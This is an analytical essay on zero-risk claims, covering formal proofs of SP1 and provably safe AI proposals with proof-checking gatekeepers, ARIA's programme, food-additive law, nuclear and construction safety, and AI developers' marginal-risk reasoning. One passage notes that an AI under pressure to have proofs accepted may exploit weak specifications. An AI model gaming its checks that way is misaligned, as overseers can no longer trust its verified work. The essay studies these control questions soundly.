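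Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and check whether they made sense. A copying error had left the theorem for an instruction called SLTI assuming that a certain value was both 0 and 1. In standard logic a contradiction implies anything, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it covered no possible case. SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly, and the corrected theorem was easy to prove. Four theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory compared SP1 with the rule for loading one byte. All six load theorems relied on unfinished proofs, which Lean lets authors mark with the word "sorry". Three more instructions had no theorem at all.

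Even the 51 good theorems each cover only a single step of a program. To conclude that a whole program runs correctly, users must also trust unverified parts of SP1 that link the steps together. Gunton credits Succinct for disclosing this in its announcement, but still considers some of the announcement's statements significantly misleading.

Succinct had published its proofs, so outsiders could examine each one. The manufacturers of VIPER had kept the gate-level designs secret, and Brock and Hunt had to interview the designers. But Gunton still couldn't tell which version of SP1 the proofs described. He recommends that developers state the version, rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes, and have both an AI and someone new to the work review them before making public claims. Succinct could have claimed that, for 51 instructions in a named version, each individual step that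 SP1 accepts matches the RISC-V definition under the listed assumptions. That claim would have been less exciting, but one counterexample would be enough to refute it.

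## Proposals for provably safe AI

So far, engineers have completed proofs mainly for programs that people designed with a proof in mind, such as seL4. Some AI researchers want to extend the method to the most advanced AI systems, and two papers set out how. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls for proof that an AI system cannot do certain kinds of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a calculated upper limit, which may be above zero, on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper with 15 others, which may be why some critics treat the two proposals as one.

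### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro observe that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. They therefore propose building sensitive machines to run a program only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a written specification. George Necula proposed this scheme, called proof-carrying code, in a 1998 thesis. The processors that run AI would check the proof first and reject the program if the check failed. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar checks.

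The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, and one existing checker is 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof. People would have to trust only the checker, the hardware and the specification, and they would write the specification with AI help.

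Large neural networks are too messy to verify easily, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Developers would use a network to discover how to do something, then turn what it had learned into ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from November 2025, Tegmark compares this to asking a scientist who has found a new way to fly a rocket to write a program rather than sit at the controls. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a similar example, with a physicist, but adds that the physicist could not write down how they recognise their own mother. Much of the plan depends on Tegmark's conjecture that as AI becomes more intelligent, it will be able to write down a larger share of what it has learned.

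The claim that proof is the *only* path rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so *Provably safe systems* argues that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way.

For a completely described computer, this is right in principle, but the proof may be far too long to find or store, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever has a proof that it is. The theorem also doesn't cover whether people get hurt unless the axioms describe people as well as the computer. The argument is a good reason to distrust unproved systems that face a clever attacker, but it doesn't show that other methods can't work.

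Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with medicine, where a company must prove to a regulator that a drug meets safety standards. But drug regulators accept statistical evidence from trials, and they approve drugs they know will harm some patients. The comparison therefore fits a standard that allows some risk better than one that requires mathematical certainty. Their 2023 paper's list of research problems includes proving that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below specified limits.

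### A bound on the probability of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues made that kind of limit central to their framework, which has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* determines whether the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The AI can still be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

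The definition doesn't require zero risk, although the word "guaranteed" suggests it. A guarantee may be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. Society should decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. Level 9 includes a proof that the probability of failure is zero "relative to the world model".

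A footnote in the paper shows how much that qualification matters. Suppose the verifier has proved that an AI never breaks its specification in the model, and that the chance of the model being wrong about any one step is at most ε. Then the chance that the AI keeps to the specification for *n* steps in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a delivery robot makes one decision a second, using a model that is wrong on one step in a million. Over a day of 86,400 decisions, the formula gives 92%, so the robot could have up to an 8% chance of breaking a specification that it provably never breaks in the model. To meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, ε would have to be about one in three quadrillion. This is a worst case, since most errors in a model do no harm. But the proof does not help reduce ε, which requires studying the world.

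People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues would often not try to predict their behavior. The model would instead include everything a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the AI stays within the specification in every case. This makes the guarantee stronger, but the AI has to act more cautiously. A self-driving car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road would hardly move on a busy street.

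One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models are possible. This reply is weak, because the verifier needs a model good enough to exclude every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. Their better reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least puts them in writing, where outsiders can dispute them. They would also monitor the system in use, switch to a trustworthy backup if events stopped matching the model, and limit the guarantee to a fixed period if necessary.

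### A DNA synthesiser that must not make certain pathogens

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from an order written in the letters A, C, G and T. Suppose a regulator lists sequences from dangerous pathogens, and the manufacturer must ensure that the machine never builds an order containing any of them. A gate can compare every stretch of each order with the list and reject the order if it finds a match. An engineer could prove that the gate's program does this correctly for every possible order, much as with the spending limit. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier tasks, which could be valuable in the near term.

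The proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list. A regulator can extend the rule to near matches, though this would also reject some harmless relatives. It can't list a pathogen that nobody has discovered. Omohundro prefers a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board would draw up. The machine would then reject unknown pathogens, along with every harmless new sequence the board hadn't yet approved. Whether the permitted sequences are safe would still depend on the board's judgement.

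Suppose instead that the machine must never make *any* sequence that could harm people. Nobody can yet write this rule as a specification. It would need a world model that could predict, from the sequence alone, what a molecule would do in a human body, whether it would spread, and what somebody might use it for. Dalrymple and colleagues also include this harder task among their examples. They ask only for verification that the risk is below a conservative limit, not that it is zero, but the verifier would still need the missing model. With a poor model, a valid upper bound on the risk would be so high that the machine would have to reject most orders.

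Tegmark and Omohundro went further in 2023, writing that AI systems for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Omohundro has since said that they never meant an automatic judge of which sequences are safe, and that they assumed a list of approved sequences. The 2023 sentence is hard to read that way. But the version with the list is a better claim, because a single unlisted sequence from the machine would refute it.

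### What the critics say

Andrew Dickson, who has criticised both papers, objects first that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its onboard software for internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so a perfect proof about the software would not reduce the other four-fifths.

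Dickson also objects that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody has the data to start such a model from. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole brain at that level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dickson adds that even with such a model and the data for it, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether the synthesiser on the bench was the one the proof described. Gunton had a milder version of this problem with SP1.

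These figures rule out a complete simulation of a person, but engineers seldom need a complete simulation to make something safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. That improvement did not require simulating bridges atom by atom. The comparison is limited, however, because a bridge has to withstand wind and traffic rather than an opponent looking for its weakest joint.

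Omohundro repeats his reply to the undecidability arguments, that engineers can choose designs simple enough to model, as chip makers do when they follow strict design rules. He adds that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events. But as a footnote in the 2024 paper concedes, even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells, which has to be observed. So the paper accepts Dickson's point about missing data and proposes to allow for it with cautious estimates.

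Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He is right that the proof adds no evidence for the model, but shifting the problem is useful when the model is easier to examine than the AI. For example, a biologist can criticise a list of sequences without knowing anything about neural networks. A model of the world economy, though, might be as hard to check as the AI it is meant to constrain.

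Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. Omohundro agrees that verifying today's language models directly is unlikely to be practical, so he would put a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world to check a proof before each action. The gatekeeper can enforce only what someone has specified. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors against each other, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a stranger's database would require a model of that database and of everything else the program might reach.

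Dickson interprets the advocates as promising failure rates of zero. One commentator found his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims fairly reasonable, but complained that he then assumed the 2024 proposal was essentially the same. The complaint is justified where zero risk is concerned. Dickson says that an estimated 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be much less interesting than a guarantee. A regulator, however, would be very interested in a reliable bound of one in 100 million. Dickson's other objections still apply to the 2024 paper, because a reliable bound needs a good world model just as much as a proof of zero risk does.

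### AI that writes its own proofs

Both proposals need AI to make proofs easy to produce, and the advocates' predictions about this have held up well. In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. For the harder job of writing both the program and the proof from a specification, which he calls vericoding, he gave rates of 27% to 82%, depending on the language.

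The figures come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, a study that Tegmark co-wrote. It counted a task as solved if at least one of several models solved it:

| Task | Best single model | At least one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove an existing program correct (Dafny) | 89% | 96% |
| Write program and proof (Dafny) | 68% | 82% |
| Write program and proof (Rust, with Verus) | 31% | 44% |
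| Write program and proof (Lean) | 18% | 27% |

The earlier 68% was one model's score, so the like-for-like rise was from 68% to 89%, which is still fast. The easier task is also narrower than "proving a program correct" suggests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the models received programs with the proof hints removed and had to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the result. Most of the vericoding tasks needed under 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original.

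Results since then have depended on the difficulty of the tasks. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system on its own solved 92.7% of the hint-restoring tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used 77 classical algorithms as tasks in all three languages, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean. By autumn 2026, AI was verifying software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app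 Signal down to the machine instructions. Tegmark's group had been working on Signal a year earlier.

So the supply of proofs is no longer the main obstacle for software of this kind. The harder question is what the proofs are about. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced another team's method for generating verified code and ran it on a standard set of simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the output should be, so Dafny had checked matters such as whether the program would finish, and not whether it gave the right answer. Only 1.9% referred to a property defined in a separate specification. (A few of the others stated a property directly in the code, which can be perfectly adequate.)

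Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any program that isn't tied to such a specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the programs it accepted still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

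An AI under pressure to get its proof accepted may also exploit gaps like these. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run further tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. It also mentions a bug in Lean itself that affected the soundness of its checking. A very small checker would reduce the danger from such bugs, but it can't reduce the danger of proving the wrong thing, which grows as people read less of what the AI writes.

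### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. It planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for a workflow that could produce world models, specifications and proofs for many fields.

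In November 2025, just before applications closed, ARIA dropped that part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the funding was meant to produce would probably arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

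The revised plan followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's new director, gives two reasons for the change. The first is again the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into modelling and verification tools that any AI can use. The second is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. It now concentrates on verified software and critical infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

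Neither reason is an admission that the critics were right about world models, but the new focus avoids much of the difficulty they pointed to, because a firewall is far easier to describe mathematically than a human body. Ammann's plan also openly addresses some of their objections. It says that people need good reason to believe that a proof describes the actual system. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, it suggests that verifiers may have to check a model for consistency rather than correctness.

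ARIA now funds work whose claims are much easier to test. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, it invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of key properties, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers tries to break each system. A claim fails if the attackers defeat a proved property while staying within the stated assumptions. Omohundro also says he focuses on protecting software, cryptography, hardware and other infrastructure against AI attacks. A critic answered that this could usefully supplement work on making AI itself behave well, but would solve only part of the problem, because a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

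The claim that proof is the *only* path to controllable AI is no easier to test than before, and neither is the hope of turning most of what a neural network has learned into verified code. The narrower work also leaves a gap that gatekeepers were supposed to close, because a verified firewall protects the power station that installs it but doesn't stop a developer elsewhere from releasing an AI with no guarantee.

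## Keeping a zero by changing what counts as risk

An organisation that can't prove zero risk can still record a zero by changing what it counts. The owner of the wet staircase could treat any risk smaller than one fall a century as zero, and improve the stairs until the estimate drops below that threshold. The risk assessment could leave out falls during a fire, on the grounds that a fire isn't a "credible" event. A supervisor could record a fall in the accident book as a stumble if the person was back at work by the afternoon. Or the owner could compare the stairs with the ladder they replaced and report that the stairs add no risk.

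Regulators, builders and AI developers have all made changes like these, sometimes for good reasons. For example, inspectors who ignore trivial risks have more time for serious ones.

### A ban on carcinogens at any dose

In 1958 the US Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe. At the urging of Congressman James Delaney, it added that no additive, whatever its dose or benefit, could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Delaney was reacting to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, quotes his view that the decision had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked".

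Scientists justified the rule to Congress by saying that they had no way to determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. When Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, gave the same reason. He promised the government would ask for the power to set limits once science could support them. Other witnesses thought a panel of experts could already identify harmless amounts, but the House committee rejected the idea.

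The ban also covered less than its wording suggests. It exempted pesticides on raw crops and substances that the government had approved before 1958, and FDA scientists still had to decide whether a test had really shown that a substance caused cancer. Merrill, who had been the agency's chief counsel in the 1970s, counted only four times that it had relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food (*FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, 1988).

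### When chemists could find smaller traces

Whether a laboratory reported zero depended on how sensitive its instruments were. According to Merrill, until 1955 chemists who found less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide usually reported none, "in all good faith". New methods then made the tests more than a thousand times as sensitive. In the early 1980s FDA researchers found 60 chemicals in 120 foods, and 39 of the chemicals were at levels that the 1955 methods would probably have missed. Toxicologists were also finding more carcinogens. A cosmetics trade association told a court that scientists had known of four human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. As a result, much more food was at risk of breaking the law, even though it had not necessarily become more dangerous.

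The FDA coped partly by redefining "no residue". In 1962 Congress had allowed farmers to give animals carcinogenic drugs such as the hormone DES, provided that approved tests found "no residue" in the meat. The FDA worked out how much of a drug people could eat without a significant increase in cancer risk, estimated how much of each kind of meat they ate, and set a limit for each kind. It then counted any amount below the limit as "no residue", even if a test detected it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a Justice Department opinion, concluded that the FDA could not find "no residue" when an approved test had detected one.

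The FDA allowed a dye called Green No. 5 even though it contained traces of p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals. The dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests, and the FDA decided that the ban on cancer-causing dyes applied only to the whole dye. An appeals court agreed in 1984.

In 1986 the agency went further and claimed a general power to ignore trivial risks. Two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists put the lifetime risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and approved both dyes. It said it would generally treat any lifetime risk below one in a million the same way.

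Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit judges ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". They agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, they cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison from mould, every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. They also saw that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer forbidden to use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that was toxic in some other way and twice as risky. But Congress had told the FDA to weigh many factors for every other hazard and none for cancer, so the judges concluded that Congress had meant the cancer rule to be rigid.

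During the lawsuit, the FDA had also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye might cause cancer in laboratory animals without "inducing" it in the legal sense. The D.C. Circuit called this the same question "in a new guise" and pointed out that the agency had plainly stated in its own notices that both dyes induced cancer. Merrill thought a floor of one in a million was arguably good policy, but he noticed that it made the clause redundant, because the clause would then apply only to additives whose risk was significant enough to fail the ordinary safety test anyway.

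The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar attempt with pesticides in 1988. The ban applied to a pesticide only if processing concentrated it, as drying grapes into raisins can. The EPA kept its approvals for four carcinogenic pesticides because it judged their risk negligible. The agricultural economists Szmedra and Ferguson explain that "negligible" generally meant one extra cancer per million people over 70 years.

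The EPA had a good argument that strict enforcement could ban one pesticide and allow a more dangerous one. The National Academy of Sciences had reported in 1987 that whether a pesticide concentrates may have little to do with how much cancer it causes. The Ninth Circuit replied in 1992 that the agency was asking judges to approve a more enlightened system than the one Congress had created, and that only Congress could make that change.

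### What the floor allowed, and how Congress adopted it

A floor of one in a million is low but not zero. If everyone in a country of 250 million people ate a chemical at that level, it would cause up to 250 cancers over 70 years, or about 3.6 a year. The true figure could well be lower, because regulators use cautious assumptions. A hundred such chemicals could cause up to about 360 cancers a year, even though a regulator assessing them one at a time would dismiss each as negligible.

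Congress changed the pesticide law in 1996 with no votes against, according to the EPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that one standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", now covers residues on both raw and processed food. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental campaign group EWG, says that officials had long taken this phrase to mean a risk of about one in a million. If so, the EPA got back roughly the floor that the court had taken away, now with the approval of elected representatives. The new law also dealt with part of the problem of adding up small risks. The EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* says that the agency must count exposure through drinking water and consider together pesticides that do harm in the same way.

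Congress left the Delaney clause in place for other additives, where it still forces bans. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets and cakes, because two studies had found cancer in male rats given large doses. The agency said that the dye causes cancer in these rats through a hormonal mechanism that doesn't occur in humans, and that the evidence doesn't support claims that it endangers people. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to change their recipes. The ban may be pointless, but the FDA followed the law openly, without claiming that the dye was dangerous or denying that the rats had developed cancer.

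### Accidents too unlikely to plan for

Nuclear engineers can't design a plant to withstand every accident they can imagine, so regulators must decide which accidents count. American rules from 1962 told companies choosing a reactor site to assume a release of radioactivity at least as hazardous as any from an accident "considered credible". In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed sorting accidents into nine classes. Applicants could leave the worst, class 9, out of their environmental reports because the commission considered such accidents so improbable. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The staff of the commission's successor agency put the accident in class 9, and in 1980 the agency withdrew the proposal.

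A claim that an accident is "not credible" is hard to dispute because it gives no probability or reason. It also discourages people from preparing for the accident, as the "safety myth" about nuclear power did in Japan before Fukushima.

Regulators now prefer to say that designers have "practically eliminated" an accident. A European Union directive, amended in 2014, sets the objective of avoiding early and large releases of radioactivity from new nuclear plants. An early release comes too soon for people nearby to take shelter or leave, and a large one affects too wide an area, or lasts too long, for limited measures to protect them. The objective sounds like a demand for zero risk. *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, by WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, explains that a designer must demonstrate practical elimination to show that a plant meets the objective.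 The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* gives international guidance on the concept.

The IAEA accepts such a claim if a sequence of events is physically impossible, or if experts are highly confident that it is extremely unlikely. Claims of physical impossibility can be very strong. In some reactors, the chain reaction slows down as the fuel heats up, which rules out certain runaway accidents however badly the operators behave. A physicist can check this kind of argument without waiting for a billion hours of accident-free operation. The argument still depends on the plant having been built as described, which an inspector can check.

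A claim that something is extremely unlikely is subject to all the difficulties of estimating rare events. The word "eliminated" therefore overstates the evidence, although a careful reader will notice the qualifier "practically". European regulators can reply that they examine each accident sequence separately and ask for a demonstration, which is much better than a general assumption that bad accidents don't happen.

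In *Development of Methodology to Assess Application of Practical Elimination*, Jung, Sivekumar and Thambirasa applied the idea to a design for an underground reactor and judged that its designers could treat an earthquake above magnitude 10 as practically eliminated. This is physically sound, because the strongest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of about 9.5, and a much stronger one would need a longer fault than any known. But the exclusion achieves little, because damage depends on the shaking at the site, and a magnitude 7 earthquake nearby can shake a plant harder than a magnitude 9 far away. Jung and colleagues also made public acceptance one of their criteria, and found that it could easily overturn their conclusion about the earthquake. Public acceptance is a good reason to make a plant stronger, but it has no bearing on whether an earthquake can happen.

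### Zero injuries on British building sites

Large British construction companies put slogans such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero" on their hoardings and websites. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, examined the publicity of five of these contractors and talked to people on their sites. Sherratt found that zero was both a philosophy and a target, and that people in head offices and on building sites understood it differently, but still thought zero had a necessary place in the industry.

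A company with a target of zero injuries has to decide which injuries count. Many companies count accidents that make a worker miss at least one day of work. If a worker breaks his wrist on Monday and his manager has him driven in on Tuesday to answer the telephone, he hasn't missed a day, and the count stays at zero.

The best-known test of these programmes is Sherratt and Dainty's *UK construction safety* (2017), which used British accident data from 2011–12 to 2014–15. The two researchers took 20 of the largest contractors and used the companies' websites to sort them into those with a zero policy and those without. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm of accident investigators, reports the results:

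| | With a zero policy | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 9 | 11 |
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | about 7 | about 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that people were slightly more likely to have a serious accident on a large site run by a contractor with a zero policy, though they urged caution.

Caution is right, because four deaths are very few. The rates imply that the companies with a zero policy did about 58% of the work, measured by turnover. If both groups were equally dangerous, there would be about a one in nine chance (0.58⁴) that all four deaths happened in the zero group. The gap between 7 and 6 could also be luck. If injuries happen independently, two equally safe groups would differ by at least that much roughly one time in six. Turnover is a crude measure of danger too, since £1 billion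 of tunnelling probably injures more people than £1 billion of office fittings.

Neucom's main objection is that a website shows what a company says, not what happens on its work sites, which the researchers didn't visit. Neucom quotes the safety director of a major contractor who called the firm's version of zero harm "a form of window dressing for clients". The objection is serious when judging whether a sincere zero programme works, but less so when judging what happens when companies announce one.

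Neucom then goes too far by proposing to count Laing O'Rourke, a contractor whose board had signed up to "Mission Zero", as a company without a zero policy. Its reason is that courts and inspectors had found basic safety failures there. Neucom believes that three of the four deaths happened at Laing O'Rourke, so the change would leave one death among the companies with a zero policy and three among the rest. But if a fatal accident can show that a company never really had a zero policy, no number of accidents could count against such policies. Neucom does have other evidence. Laing O'Rourke's own head of safety, for example, openly scorned zero harm. To use such evidence fairly, though, someone would have to inspect all 20 companies by the same rules, preferably without knowing where people had died.

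The study is too weak to show that zero policies cause injuries. It is evidence against a dramatic benefit, unless companies with worse records were more likely to adopt a zero policy, which is possible.

### A commitment or a target

Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) defend zero as a commitment in *Vision Zero*, but they accept much of what critics say about companies that use it as a target and hold people to account for reaching it. They think these companies have misunderstood the idea. They cite studies, which they admit are limited, of committed firms where managers asked questions instead of giving orders, workers had more say, and safety often improved significantly.

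In *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, Sherratt and Dainty respond by asking why zero accidents isn't the goal if all accidents are preventable, as the defenders hold, and why the name includes zero if it isn't the goal. They add that an idea people misunderstand so easily may not work well in practice. They also dispute one of the success stories, an aluminium smelter in New Zealand. In their reading, the smelter did pursue zero as a goal, and it cut injuries by persistently applying the standard method of removing hazards before relying on rules and protective equipment.

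Both sides could be right about different companies. Bonuses for a clean record give people a reason to hide injuries, but a manager can treat every injury as a failure worth investigating without offering them.

There is good evidence that companies hide injuries, though it isn't specific to zero programmes. In 2008 Tahira Probst and two colleagues compared official injury logs with medical insurance claims for 38 contractors on a large American construction site. The logs showed about 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, and about 11 more per 100 should have been recorded. Companies whose workers described a poor attitude to safety had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. A low injury count may therefore reflect a company's record-keeping more than the safety of its sites.

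Deaths are much harder to hide, so they make a better check, but a single company seldom has enough of them to show a trend. A company also can't assume that fewer small accidents will mean fewer deaths. Laing O'Rourke's head of safety told Construction Manager, a trade magazine, that research had found no correlation between the two. Zwetsloot and colleagues also accept that attention to minor risks doesn't automatically reduce severe ones. A company that spends its time preventing cuts and twisted ankles may get close to zero accidents without making its cranes any safer.

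### What Sweden counts as a road death

Sweden's Vision Zero for roads provides better evidence, because a whole country has enough road deaths to show a trend. Deaths on Swedish roads fell by 59%, from 541 in 1997, when parliament adopted the policy, to 221 in 2019. Over the same period, deaths in Great Britain fell by 51%, from 3,599 to 1,752, without a national goal of zero. Cars, hospitals and road design improved in both countries. The comparison is consistent with Vision Zero having helped, but not with it having caused most of the fall.

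The evidence is stronger for particular measures the policy encouraged. Swedish engineers put steel cable barriers down the middle of many busy rural roads to prevent fatal head-on collisions, and deaths on those roads fell by well over half. Other countries could build the same barriers without adopting the goal. A government that has promised to aim for zero may be more willing to pay for them, though that is hard to measure.

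Sweden has also changed what it counts as a road death, excluding suicides from its official figure since 2010. This is reasonable, because a barrier designed for drivers who drift out of their lane does little to stop someone from stepping in front of a lorry on purpose. The authorities announced the change and still count the suicides separately, but anyone who compares a recent year with 1997 needs to allow for it. Sweden missed its first interim target, to halve deaths by 2007, by a wide margin. It didn't redefine a road death to meet that target, and a later government set a new one.

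### Measuring AI risk against a moving baseline

AI developers seldom promise zero risk, but they can get to zero by measuring marginal risk, which counts only the risk a model adds to the baseline. Suppose a novice with a search engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain poison, and a new model raises this to 1.1 in 1,000. The marginal risk is 0.1 in 1,000.

The risk a model adds beyond existing sources is often the right thing to measure. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that many warnings about openly released models did not account for what people could already do with the internet. If a library has the same instructions a model would give, keeping the model secret doesn't protect anyone from them. Counting every harmful fact a model can provide would, by the same standard, justify banning chemistry textbooks.

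Other AI models become part of the baseline, which can hide the total increase in risk. If ten models in a row each raise the novice's chance by 10% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small increase. But together they raise the chance from one in 1,000 to about 2.6 in 1,000 (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), and nobody has approved that total. The hundred chemicals had the same problem, though each of them at least had a fixed floor.

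Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can claim that its own release adds zero marginal risk because a criminal could have used the other model instead, even though the two releases together have made the world more dangerous. Meta's safety framework of February 2025 comes close to this reasoning, because it sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model would also enable that scenario, Meta's model arguably doesn't uniquely enable it.

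A risk assessment can also leave out risks because nobody has listed them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. A developer can then find no unacceptable risk among the scenarios it considered, as nuclear planners did when they considered only credible accidents.

### Developers that revised their own limits

Under risk management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, organisations choose their criteria at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. When an organisation changes its criteria after seeing the results, outsiders find it hard to tell whether it has learned something or simply wants a different answer. AI developers have made several such changes as their models improved.

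In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That makes a competitor's behaviour part of the baseline against which OpenAI judges risk. To make an adjustment, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

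Anthropic made a smaller change the next month. Its policy required stronger security against theft for models above a certain level of ability. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to protect against theft by some employees who already had access to sensitive systems. Anthropic recorded the revision in the policy's published list of changes. There is a case for the change, since a skilled and trusted insider is far harder to stop than an outsider. But the timing made it look as though the company had changed the standard to match the security it already had.

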